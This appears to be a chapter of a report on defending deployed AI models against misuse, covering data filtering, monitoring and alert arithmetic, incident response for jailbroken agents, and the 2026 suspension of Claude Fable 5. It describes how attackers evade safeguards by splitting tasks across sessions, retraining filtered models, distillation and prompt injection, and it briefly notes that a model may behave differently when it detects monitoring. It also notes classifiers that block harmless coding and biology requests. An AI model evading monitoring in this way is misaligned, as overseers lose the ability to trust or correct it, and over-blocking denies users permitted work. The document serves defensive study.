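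Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at Britain's AI Security Institute, ran a similar experiment on models that process protein sequences. They removed viral proteins from the training data and found that the models became worse at tasks involving viruses but not at others. Larger models lost more performance and cost more to restore, but restoring even the largest, which had 3 billion parameters, cost only about $80. Most of the loss came from one family of viruses, and there was almost none for some other families.

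Developers may be able to raise this cost. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and, at intervals during pretraining, also trained the model to predict such text badly. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much further training to acquire the medical knowledge as one trained with filtering alone. If the cost of an attack rose 20-fold, a $100 attack would cost $2,000, which many individuals could still afford.

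Further training is less of a threat to a model that the developer runs on its own computers, since attackers cannot change the weights without permission. The more important limit is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues found this when the material was in the prompt, as it would be after a web search. Developers therefore still need classifiers and control over what a search tool returns. In their study, adding a method that disrupts the model's processing of harmful material helped, but no defence withstood attacks that combined further training with supplied information.

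Data filtering has a trade-off similar to over-refusal. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), developers must either leave in some dangerous content or remove text that the model needs for general abilities. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes filtering individual tokens rather than whole documents, because unwanted passages often occur in otherwise harmless documents, and removing these discards good material. The problem is probably worse for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, because much of the knowledge needed to attack software is also needed to write and repair it.

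*Beyond Data Filtering* proposes confining knowledge of a subject to a chosen set of the model's parameters, which the developer can later remove. In a test on Wikipedia articles, this removed more knowledge of biology than data filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge. Maiwald and colleagues point out that a developer could also produce two models from one training run this way and reserve the full version for trusted users such as vaccine researchers.

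Most leading developers already do some basic filtering of their training data, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. This filtering happens before the model is trained, so it cannot be used to respond to a particular jailbreak. A developer that finds a gap in its filter cannot close the gap until it trains its next model, and must rely on classifier updates until then.

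## How to monitor a model in use

Developers can retrain a classifier only against jailbreaks they know about. Red-teamers and outside researchers report some of them, but people who misuse a model have good reason to keep theirs secret. Developers therefore also monitor how people use the deployed model, which can reveal attacks that no tester thought to try.

In May 2026, Anthropic discovered a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude in countries where the company does not offer it. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the platform's developers had built a mechanism that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. A red team that attacked only Claude would not have found this mechanism, because the virologists could get an answer without defeating Claude's safeguards.

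Monitoring also shows whether an update has stopped a jailbreak. If a developer finds 40 successful uses of the jailbreak in the week before the update and two in the week after, the update has probably worked. But attackers may have switched to a variation that the monitoring misses, especially if the developer trained the classifier and the monitor on the same examples.

### What each kind of monitoring can see

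| Method | Can see | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking in real time | The prompt and the answer, before the user has all of it | The purpose of a harmless-looking request; other sessions |
| Later review of stored conversations | Whole conversations; old uses of a newly reported jailbreak | Anything the developer did not store; harm done before the review |
| Patterns across one or several accounts | Work divided among sessions; accounts that share infrastructure | Fresh identities; many people behind one account |
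| Outside intelligence | Jailbreaks for sale on forums; what users do on other services | Methods that attackers keep to themselves |

Only real-time blocking can stop an answer from reaching the user, but a live classifier usually checks only one conversation at a time. Later, the developer can search old logs for a newly reported jailbreak and find out who was already using it.

Both methods are less effective when an attacker divides a harmful task into parts that look harmless. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. It hid the software's purpose and split the work among sessions so that no single session revealed its intent. The safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. In an Iranian case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the user broke the work into smaller tasks.

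Sometimes a model is misused without any single exchange looking suspicious. Anthropic found a Chinese studio that ran more than 4,700 invented characters on dating apps, where they talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The studio told its customers that the characters were human. Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play, so even an excellent classifier that judged each one separately would have let them through.

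A developer can look for such schemes by comparing sessions, volumes and connections between accounts. But an account may have several users, or be used by someone other than its owner. Anthropic investigated one account that belonged to a reseller and served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. In another case, criminals used a stolen access key for about three weeks, so their traffic appeared under the rightful owner's account. Links between accounts can also lead to harmless work. Of nine accounts connected to a Russian team that was developing a drone swarm, eight had been used only for ordinary freelance jobs.

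Counting attack techniques is a poor way to identify the most dangerous accounts. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse and gave each a risk score out of 100. The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its score (0.27). Requests for help moving between computers inside a breached network were a better sign. The 54 accounts that made such requests averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832. The researchers, all at Anthropic, devised the score, and Claude graded part of it, so the ranking still needs an independent check.

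Information from outside sources can reveal what a developer's own logs do not contain. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation into a scam operation in Cambodia that began with a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a ChatGPT account registered with an email address that had reportedly been used to send phishing messages.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a network of X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had leaked. None of the accounts appeared to have posted text written by OpenAI's models, so a search of ChatGPT conversations would not have found them. OpenAI connected them to a group of ChatGPT users by studying which posts the accounts repeated and when. Such connections are less certain than a match in the company's own records.

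Attackers may also use different models for different parts of one operation, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out. Each developer may then see only the harmless-looking part that its own model handled. Sharing intelligence can help, but a developer still has to work out which of its own millions of conversations to read.

### Why most alerts are false

Misuse is rare, so even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. In a hypothetical example, a service handles 100 million conversations a week, of which 100 are malicious. A detector catches 90% of the malicious conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Everything it flags goes to a second detector, which catches 90% of the malicious conversations it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The two detectors' errors are independent.

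| | Malicious | Harmless | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | About 100 million | |
| Flagged by the first detector | 90 | About 100,000 | 0.09% |
| Flagged by both | 81 | About 1,000 | About 7% |

If each flagged conversation takes ten minutes to read, the first detector alone would require more than 400 full-time reviewers. With the second detector, five reviewers could read every alert, though about 12 of every 13 would still be false.

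This improvement depends on the two detectors making different mistakes. A pharmacology lecturer's questions about lethal doses may set off both detectors for the same reason. If the second detector wrongly flags half of the harmless conversations it receives, about 50,000 false alarms remain, and only about one alert in 600 is real.

Shared blind spots also leave missed attacks undiscovered. The second detector checks only conversations the first has flagged, so it cannot catch the ten malicious ones that the first missed. The developer could instead run it on all traffic. It would then catch about nine of the ten if the two detectors' errors were independent, but none if they had the same blind spots. Either way, it would also flag about a million harmless conversations. Two detectors that one team trained on the same examples probably share many blind spots. A detector that uses other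 evidence, such as the actions an agent took, is more likely to catch attacks that the first missed.

Persistent attackers are easier to catch because they give a detector many chances. Suppose a weak detector flags 20% of an attacker's conversations and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. An attacker with 30 conversations would average six flags, while an honest user with 1,000 conversations would average one. If the developer reviews accounts with at least four flags, it will catch about 88% of these attackers and also review about 2% of these honest users. This again assumes independent errors, but a toxicologist's work may set off the detector every day, and an attacker who divides the work well may never reach four flags.

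Arithmetic like this may help explain why Anthropic lowered the priority of later monitoring for its weapons safeguards. Such monitoring becomes more useful when something such as a tip or a newly reported jailbreak narrows the search.

### What the published figures show

Developers publish how much misuse they stop, but not what share of all misuse that is. The January edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) covers the second half of 2025, and Anthropic updated the figures in July.

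| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Overturned bans as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |

The number of bans rose almost eightfold, possibly because more people misused Claude, Anthropic got better at catching them, or it enforced its rules more strictly. The figures also include bans for using Claude from an unsupported country or breaking other terms of service, and Anthropic does not separate them by reason. The figures don't show what share of rule-breaking accounts Anthropic caught. That share would be 95% if 12 million accounts broke the rules in early 2026, but only about half if 23 million did.

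The appeals give slightly more evidence about false alarms. A larger share of them succeeded in 2026, which suggests that the additional bans included more mistakes. If the 10.6% applied to every banned account, about 1.2 million bans would have been wrong. The true number is probably lower, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. But some of those wrongly banned will have opened a new account or left without appealing.

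Case reports give better evidence that monitoring finds serious misuse. OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a large extortion operation and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware written by AI. But companies choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic describes the cases in its 2026 report as the most notable, not as typical.

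The same caution applies to trends. Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from about 33% in the first half of their study to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also selected accounts with enough detail to classify, which presumably favors users who carry an attack through over those who ask a few questions and give up.

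A developer can estimate its detection rate by running its monitor on known attacks. In 2025 Anthropic planned to run its monitoring classifiers on traffic from its bug bounty, where it knows people are trying to get past the safeguards. If testers succeed 200 times and the monitor flags 150 of those attacks, it catches 75% of successful attacks like theirs. The rate may be lower for criminals, who have to hide from the developer, than for testers, who have permission and want to be paid.

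Developers can also check their detection rate against outside tips. If other companies report 20 malicious accounts and the developer had already flagged 15 of them, this also suggests a rate of 75%, though only for accounts that outsiders could notice. Reading random unflagged conversations is almost useless for estimating the rate. In the invented service, ten malicious conversations escape the first detector, and staff who read 10,000 random unflagged conversations would have only about a 0.1% chance of finding one of them.

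### NIST's work on monitoring

NIST's recommendation that developers keep updating their safeguards relies on someone noticing when the safeguards fail. In March 2026, three months before making that recommendation, NIST published a study of how difficult this is, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The study draws on 87 papers and three workshops with practitioners. It describes problems but sets no requirements.

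Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories:

- functionality, or whether the system still works as intended
- operations, or whether the service stays available
- human factors, or how people and the system interact
- security against attacks and misuse
- compliance with laws and other rules
- large-scale effects on people.

Jailbreaks fall mainly under security, but the only barrier the study lists specifically for security is that a model may behave differently when it detects monitoring. This is a separate problem from a user deceiving the model. The study lists the difficulties that matter most for jailbreaks under other headings.

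One obstacle to monitoring is the lack of ground truth, meaning reliable information about which outputs were wrong. In live use, this information often comes late, costs a lot or does not exist, so developers cannot simply count the attacks they missed. Another obstacle is weak enforcement of terms of service. Workshop participants said that many organisations do not check whether others have retrained their models for forbidden purposes, such as generating images of child sexual abuse.

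Participants also repeatedly asked who should monitor the model and who should act on the findings. Rao and colleagues leave this open. For jailbreaks, it makes sense to divide the work by what each party can see. The developer can compare traffic from many customers and recognise a method that appears in several products. The deploying company knows what normal use of its own product looks like and can check the consequences. The home insurer in the earlier example can compare each payment its assistant approves with its claims records, which is much easier than judging from a conversation whether the customer was honest.

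Nobody can monitor a downloadable model in this way once people run it on their own computers. Workshop participants pointed out that such models are harder to monitor and impossible to withdraw.

### Privacy and customers who want no data kept

Monitoring requires software, and sometimes staff, to examine private conversations. In the invented service, reviewers would read about 1,000 harmless conversations every week to find 81 malicious ones. Removing names does not fully protect users. Rao and colleagues cite research on AI agents which found that timestamps and activity details could still help someone identify a user.

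Some business customers want a developer to keep none of their data, an arrangement known as zero data retention. A hospital or law firm, for instance, may have a duty of confidentiality, and conversations cannot be stolen from the developer if it never stored them. But the developer then cannot review conversations later and loses much of its ability to recognise patterns across sessions.

Anthropic reports that the virologists' platform used a zero-retention service to hide what its users wrote. Anthropic banned all the associated accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days, and its users continued to reach Claude through partners whose data Anthropic did not keep. The company concludes that it can offer advanced biological abilities safely only if it verifies users and keeps some data. This is the developer's side of the argument. The case is good evidence against offering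 zero retention to resellers that conceal their customers, but weaker evidence against offering it to a hospital that knows its own staff.

Developers and customers have several ways to reduce the conflict, each with its own weakness:

- **Block without storing.** A real-time classifier can score a conversation that the developer then deletes. In the virologists' case, the evidence indicated that Anthropic's biology classifier had blocked all the exchanges connected with the request that started the investigation. A developer could also keep a count of blocked requests for each customer without keeping the text, and ask questions if the count rises sharply.
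- **Keep only flagged conversations.** In the invented service, the developer could then delete 99.9% of its traffic. It would lose the conversations its detector had missed, and with them the harmless-looking parts of a divided project.
- **Study summaries of many conversations.** Anthropic's tool Clio gives an overview of how people use Claude without exposing individual chats. Rao and colleagues describe a trade-off between privacy and detail, and note that Clio cannot determine users' intentions with certainty. A hundred malicious conversations among 100 million would probably disappear in such a summary.
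- **Let the customer monitor.** The logs can stay inside the customer's organisation, with its own staff reviewing the alerts. This suits an honest and competent customer, but it is no protection against a reseller that profits from the misuse.

A developer could combine these by offering zero retention to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked, and keeping everyone else's flagged conversations for a limited time. Checking identities also reduces privacy, but it affects organisations more than the individuals who talk to their chatbots.

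Privacy also limits how a developer can share its findings. Rao and colleagues report that logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and that promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. A developer that wants to warn others may therefore have to describe the jailbreak method without sharing the conversations.

### From an alert to a test or an incident

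An alert is only useful if someone knows what to do with it, so a reviewer's verdict should determine the next step. One workshop participant told NIST that the plan for handling an anomaly was often unclear. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company's investigators examine the activity, identify who is behind it where they can, ban the accounts, improve the safeguards and then share what they have learned.

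- If the conversation was harmless, the reviewer removes personal details and adds the request to the set used to test for over-refusal.
- If the safeguards blocked a real attack, red-teamers try variations of it, since the attacker will probably do the same.
- If a jailbreak succeeded, the developer reproduces and rates it, stores it as a regression test and searches its logs for other users of the method.
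- If harm is under way or likely, the reviewer declares an incident, and the people responsible for containing it start work before anyone has finished the rating.

Even a blocked request can deserve a full investigation. Anthropic found the virologists' platform because its classifier had blocked one request for help with a grant application. Investigators followed it up because the proposed research could make a virus more dangerous and was to take place at a military institute. No developer could examine every blocked request so closely, so developers need rules for choosing which ones to investigate, based on the subject, the user and the account's other activity.

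The insurer's assistant normally approves about 40 payments a day, each of $200 or less. One Tuesday it approves 70, and the insurer checks them against its claims records and finds that 25 have no matching damage report. Most of those 25 customers had uploaded nearly identical documents. If a hailstorm had caused the increase, the records would have contained matching damage reports and the insurer would have closed the alert after this check. Instead, it declares an incident and suspends automatic payments. Its security engineer then adds several variations of the document to the Monday regression tests and reports the weakness to the model's developer.

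The insurer has lost at most $5,000 because it compares payments with claims every day. If it compared them only once a month, the same fraud could continue for 30 days and cost $150,000.

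## How to limit harm and recover after a jailbreak

The insurer lost no more than $5,000, partly because staff noticed the fraud within a day and partly because it had never let its assistant approve more than $200 at a time. That limit still held after the attack succeeded. Operational resilience is the ability to limit the impact of a successful attack and recover from it quickly.

NIST developed the idea for computer systems in general. *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2021) assumes that an attacker will get past the defences and stay inside for a long time. It defines resilience as the ability to anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to attacks and other disruptions. Withstanding an attack means keeping essential work going while it happens, which an organisation can do without detecting the attack. The $200 limit, for example, restricts every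 false payment, whether or not anyone recognises it.

A later NIST guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), covers what to do once someone has noticed an incident. It uses a legal definition of "incident" that includes violations of acceptable use policies, so a successful jailbreak would normally count even if nobody broke into a computer. Nelson and colleagues write that organisations used to recover from most incidents within a day or two, but now often need weeks or months.

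Neither guide is specifically about language models. Restoring systems from a clean backup is a standard remedy that often works after a break-in, but it works badly after a jailbreak. A jailbreak usually leaves the model unchanged, so a clean copy has the same weakness. The company instead has to restore whatever the model acted on, such as payments and customer records. It should also delete any notes the model saved during the attack, because they may contain the attacker's instructions.

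### Limits that hold when the model fails

In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued that designers should plan for prompt injection to succeed. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* contrasts it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands separate from data. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* reports the agency's warning that prompt injection may be worse and harder to counter.

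The NCSC post suggests thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using its special privileges on the attacker's behalf. Developers can fix this flaw in conventional software, but the post argues that they cannot fix it in a language model and should therefore try to reduce both the risk and the impact of an attack. The same reasoning applies when a customer jailbreaks a company's assistant to misuse its tools.

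Ordinary software outside the model should enforce the most important limits. A jailbreak may get the model to disregard a system prompt instruction to refund no more than $200. If the payment system enforces that limit, it will reject larger refunds whatever the model writes.

| Measure | Effect after a successful jailbreak | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Few permissions | The agent cannot reach other data or tools | Staff do the tasks it cannot |
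| Human approval | The agent cannot complete a consequential action alone | Delay; reviewers may approve without reading |
| Spending and rate limits | Losses stop at a set amount per action, hour or day | Honest customers wait on busy days |
| Separate access tiers | Fewer people can reach the most dangerous abilities | Checking applicants; some defenders wait |
| Fallback model | Service continues while the main model is off | A second model to test and maintain |

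*General AI security for organisations*, by the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man, advises companies to connect an AI tool only to the folders, mailboxes or systems it needs, and to separate permission to read from permission to write. An email assistant that can read but not send could not have sent the resignation letter in OpenAI's demonstration. Read access can also cause harm, because a jailbroken assistant may show one customer another's records. The company can prevent this by giving the assistant access only to the records of the customer who has logged in.

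Human approval works best for rare and serious actions. A reviewer who sees 500 requests a day, 499 of them harmless, will probably start approving them without much thought. Ross and colleagues warn that protective techniques can conflict. For instance, a fallback model keeps the service running but gives attackers a second model to jailbreak. The company should place the same limits on its tools whichever model is using them.

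### Tiered access to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has separate access tiers for GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities. On 1 September 2026 it announced that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity under its own rules. According to OpenAI, Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

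Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but the company declined to name the organisations. OpenAI planned to monitor how Astra performed in this group before offering more access through a tier called Daybreak Blue.

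That tier already existed for earlier models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers for approved defenders in August. According to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*, Daybreak Blue provides general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Some members of the programme can also use GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is less likely to refuse higher-risk tasks. The partners include Cisco, IBM and Cloudflare, which will use the models to protect their customers.

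Access tiers reduce the number of people who could misuse an ability, and they make an incident easier to contain. If one approved company's account behaves suspiciously, OpenAI knows whom to contact and can suspend that company while the others continue working. But thieves have a strong reason to steal an approved account, and a dishonest employee at an approved company may misuse its access.

An earlier programme, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, has rules that address some of this. Members may test only systems that they own or have permission to test. They may not sell or share their access, or build it into products for outside customers. These rules should make it harder for unknown users to hide behind an approved account, as they did behind the reseller that Anthropic investigated. Members have to arrange zero data retention separately.

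Access tiers offer less protection when they all use the same underlying model. For example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 is Claude Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted for a small group of approved users, so a serious enough jailbreak of Fable 5 could give anyone the abilities reserved for that group. Using a less capable model in the lower tier would avoid this problem, but ordinary users would then lose the better model for harmless work too.

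### Detecting, containing and restoring

An organisation can judge its response by measuring three periods:

- **Time to detect** runs from the first successful misuse until someone recognises the incident.
- **Time to contain** runs from that moment until the attack can do no further harm.
- **Time to restore** runs from containment until normal service returns.

If an attack does harm at a steady rate, the total harm depends on the time to detect the attack plus the time to contain it. The disruption from lost service depends mainly on the time to restore it. If a company reports only one overall "response time", readers could miss that detection was slow because the repair was quick.

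Containment should start with the narrowest measure that will reliably stop the harm. If one customer is abusing an agent, closing that account may be enough. If the jailbreak has spread to many accounts, the company can switch off the tool being abused and let the agent continue to answer questions. But if the answers themselves are harmful, the developer has to block the jailbreak or suspend the model, because switching off a tool won't stop the harm.

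Nelson and colleagues recommend choosing criteria for these decisions in advance and considering how long each measure should last. An emergency workaround might have to end within hours, and a temporary one within two weeks. They also suggest authorising outside providers to contain some incidents automatically. For example, a shop could arrange for its payment processor to stop refunds after an unusual number, even overnight when no employee is available.

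Before staff change anything else, they should copy the conversations, the system prompt and the records of what each tool did, and record the model version. This information helps them find the cause and identify the people affected. They should act quickly because logs may soon be deleted. Anthropic requires all traffic on Fable 5 and similarly capable models to be kept for 30 days, and deletes it afterwards in almost all cases. If a customer reports an attack 25 days after it happened, Anthropic has five days to exempt the relevant logs from deletion.

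Staff then have to find out how far the attack reached. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search can let an incident continue unnoticed on other targets. A company that finds a jailbreak in its shopping assistant should therefore also search the logs of its other products that use the same model.

Investigators sometimes let an attacker continue in an isolated copy of the system to learn more. The NIST guide advises consulting lawyers first, because the delay in stopping the attacker can be dangerous. For a refund agent, the copy could have a tool that only simulates payments. The approach makes little sense against someone seeking weapons instructions, since a convincing copy would have to provide real ones.

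Ross and colleagues note that attackers may exploit the confusion of recovery to get back in, and that it is hard to decide how far to trust each restored function. A company can restore an agent's powers in stages, first allowing it to read, then to propose actions for staff to approve, and finally to act alone under low limits. At each stage, staff should rerun the regression tests and the harmless requests. The company must also notify customers, regulators and others as laws and contracts require.

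Nelson and colleagues recommend finishing with a report on the incident, the response and the lessons. But they advise sharing urgent lessons immediately, since another team may be facing the same attack.

### A response plan for a refund agent

A hypothetical online retailer has a customer-service agent that can issue refunds of up to $150 each. On a normal day it issues about 200 refunds, worth $8,000 in total. At 8 pm one Friday, a thief with many accounts uses a jailbreak to make the agent refund orders that never existed. The thief's software obtains a $150 refund every ten seconds, or $54,000 an hour. The finance staff return at 9 am on Monday, 61 hours later.

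Suppose the retailer had set a daily refund cap of $12,000, 50% more than it normally refunds in a day. Once refunds reached the cap, the payment system would have sent all further requests to staff until midnight. The table shows the maximum loss with and without the cap.

| | Staff stop the attack after 1 hour | Staff stop it on Monday morning |
|---|---|---|
| No daily cap | $54,000 | About $3.3 million |
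| Daily cap of $12,000 | $12,000 | $48,000 |

The $48,000 is four full daily caps, from Friday to Monday. With the cap, the retailer would lose less over an unattended weekend than in one hour without it. The actual loss would probably be below $48,000, because honest customers would have used most of Friday's allowance by 8 pm.

The retailer's plan has eight steps:

1. **Detect.** The payment system alerts the duty manager when refunds reach the cap. In this attack that happens within 14 minutes.
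2. **Contain.** The manager switches off the refund tool but leaves the agent able to answer questions. Closing accounts one at a time would be too slow.
3. **Preserve.** An engineer copies the conversations, refund records, system prompt and model version, and asks the model's developer to keep its own logs.
4. **Assess.** Staff compare every refund from the past month with an order, since the thief may have tried the method on a small scale first. They also check whether the agent disclosed any customer's data.
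5. **Recover the money.** The finance team cancels refunds that have not yet left the company and asks its bank to reverse the rest.
6. **Notify.** The retailer reports the jailbreak to the model's developer, and informs customers, police and regulators where necessary.
7. **Restore.** Staff decide all refunds at first. After a fix passes the tests, the agent can issue refunds of up to $30 under a daily cap of $2,000. If a week passes without trouble, the old limits return.
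8. **Revise.** Engineers store the attack as a regression test. They also change the payment system so that it pays only for an order that exists, and only to the card that the customer used.

The last change would have stopped this theft even though the jailbreak succeeded. It would not stop a thief who buys goods, keeps them and persuades the agent to return the money, so the retailer still needs the cap.

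A cap also gives the manager time to think, because once it is used up, the thief can take nothing more until midnight. Without a cap, a real attack could cost another $54,000 for every hour the manager spends investigating. Even a 1% chance of a real attack would then mean an expected loss of $540 an hour, so if switching off automatic refunds costs $300 an hour in extra staff time, the manager should do it.

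However, the cap sometimes makes honest customers wait. If a faulty product leads to 100 more refund requests than the cap allows, and each takes an employee three minutes, employees have five hours of extra work. A thief could also use up the cap just to disrupt the service. A separate limit for each customer makes this harder.

It also helps to hold each refund for 24 hours before paying it. Staff could then cancel every false refund if they stopped the attack after an hour, but only those from the previous 24 hours if they stopped it on Monday.

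### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The retailer could contain the attack by switching off one tool, but in June 2026 Anthropic had to switch off an entire model for everyone, three days after releasing it.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Testers in an external bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test, and Anthropic acknowledged that preventing all universal jailbreaks was probably impossible. It aimed to make any that remained so slow and costly to use that the company could stop them before they caused large-scale harm.

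On Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials about a report in which its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* describes what happened next, relying mostly on unnamed sources. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. An official told Axios that the government spent hours on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a call at 1 pm Eastern time to take down both models within 90 minutes because of a national security threat, and was given no further details.

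Anthropic did not comply with that demand. At 5:21 pm it received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the ban included its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for every customer. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm.

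Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*, points out that this missing check turned a restriction on some users into a complete shutdown. A company can suspend a group of users only if it already knows who belongs to it. But collecting every user's nationality would seriously reduce users' privacy, and few developers would have expected to need that information.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Anthropic wrote on 12 June that the method was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The model had found a few minor, known flaws. On 30 June Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. In the company's tests, described earlier, weaker models produced the same results.

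Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion, because the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders normally ask.

Officials believed that the bypass gave access to some of Mythos's abilities and threatened national security. One told Axios that the government did not view other models as comparable threats because none exceeded the bar Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and of dismissing the problem as isolated. The source believed the government would not have intervened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access.

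Officials may have worried that the same method could obtain more than Amazon had reported. But the government's letter gave no specifics about its concern, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials had evidence of anything worse.

Anthropic might have been able to respond more narrowly by sending every request about software security to Claude Opus 4.8 for a few days while it investigated. Fable 5 had already been sending blocked requests there since its launch. This would have inconvenienced programmers, but other customers could have kept using Fable 5. It is unknown whether the government would have accepted this.

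Service came back in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected US organisations. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but returned first, presumably because the government could approve each user. By 30 June Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls. According to DW, Anthropic announced their removal late that day. Fable 5 returned on Anthropic's own services on 1 July and, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services soon afterwards.

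Some accounts put the suspension at 18 days and others at 19 because they use different end dates. The export controls lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June. Customers of Anthropic's own services went 19 days without Fable 5, from 12 June to 1 July. The government approved access to Mythos 5 for selected users after 14 days.

Containment took less than five hours after the directive arrived, so restoration accounted for nearly all of the disruption. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it had worked with the government, Amazon and other partners over the previous two weeks to review the report and the evidence. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referred to weeks of talks in a letter on 26 June. Anthropic did not say how long the new classifier took to train.

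The service returned with a new classifier that flagged harmless coding requests more often, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users also found basic biology questions blocked.

### What customers without a fallback lost

A company whose product worked only with Fable 5 lost the product's AI functions on a Friday night, with no date for their return. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned affected companies of service interruptions but gave no figures for losses. Few companies could have built an essential product around a model that had been available for three days, but some products switch automatically to the newest model, so a company could have come to depend on Fable 5 without deciding to.

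This dependence may be hard to find. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check internal tools, sales platforms and code-management systems for connections to the suspended models. They also had to look for abbreviated model names and automatic routing, which can hide which model is in use. A company that keeps an up-to-date list of these connections can skip most of this search.

Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models remained available, so customers did not have to wait for Fable 5. Suppose a product earned $20,000 a day and could not work without a model. The company would lose $380,000 in revenue if it waited the full 19 days, or $100,000 if it took five days to find every connection to Fable 5, test Opus 4.8 and switch. A company that had tested a fallback in advance could have switched the same evening and lost very little, although its product might have been worse at difficult tasks.

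The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned against switching models without checks. A company may first have to review its promises to customers, its rules on handling data and any regulations for its industry, which is easier to do before an emergency. The firm also recommends keeping a record of when access to the old model ended and which model replaced it.

An older model from the same developer is usually the easiest fallback, because it works with the same software and contract. But it would not help if the developer's whole service failed or a government restricted the developer. A model from another developer protects against that but requires more testing. A company could also keep a downloadable model on its own computers, which no outside company can switch off remotely.

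### Harm that recovery cannot undo

A downloadable model is useful as a fallback because its maker cannot withdraw it, but this also makes its jailbreaks impossible to contain. The maker can publish a safer version and ask websites to remove the old one, but cannot delete copies that people already have or make them install an update. Owners can also remove the model's safeguards.

A developer should test a model more thoroughly before releasing its weights than before offering it through the developer's own service. The developer can correct a bad decision on its own service the same day, but once it releases the weights, any dangerous abilities remain available for as long as anyone keeps a copy. The best time to limit those abilities is during training, for example by filtering the data, although that protection is also imperfect.

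Outsiders can copy some of a model's abilities even when it runs only on the developer's computers. They can do this through distillation, which means training another model on a large number of the first model's answers. Anthropic warns that people could distill Fable 5 into models that are nearly as capable but lack its safeguards. It therefore sends Opus 4.8 the requests that look like part of a distillation attempt. If an attempt succeeds before Anthropic notices, closing the accounts will not remove the copied abilities from the new model.

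Information is hard to take back. If a jailbroken model tells someone how to make a nerve agent, the developer can close the account and report the person to the police. Those steps may prevent an attack, but the person still has the instructions and can pass them on. Harm is easier to limit when a model reveals a software flaw, because the software's maker can distribute a patch, though attackers may break into some computers before their owners install it.

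| Harm | What recovery can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| False refunds | Cancel or reverse payments; absorb the rest | Recover all the money |
| Deleted or altered records | Restore a backup | Undo decisions based on false records |
| Leaked customer data | Change passwords and account numbers; warn people | Make medical or private details secret again |
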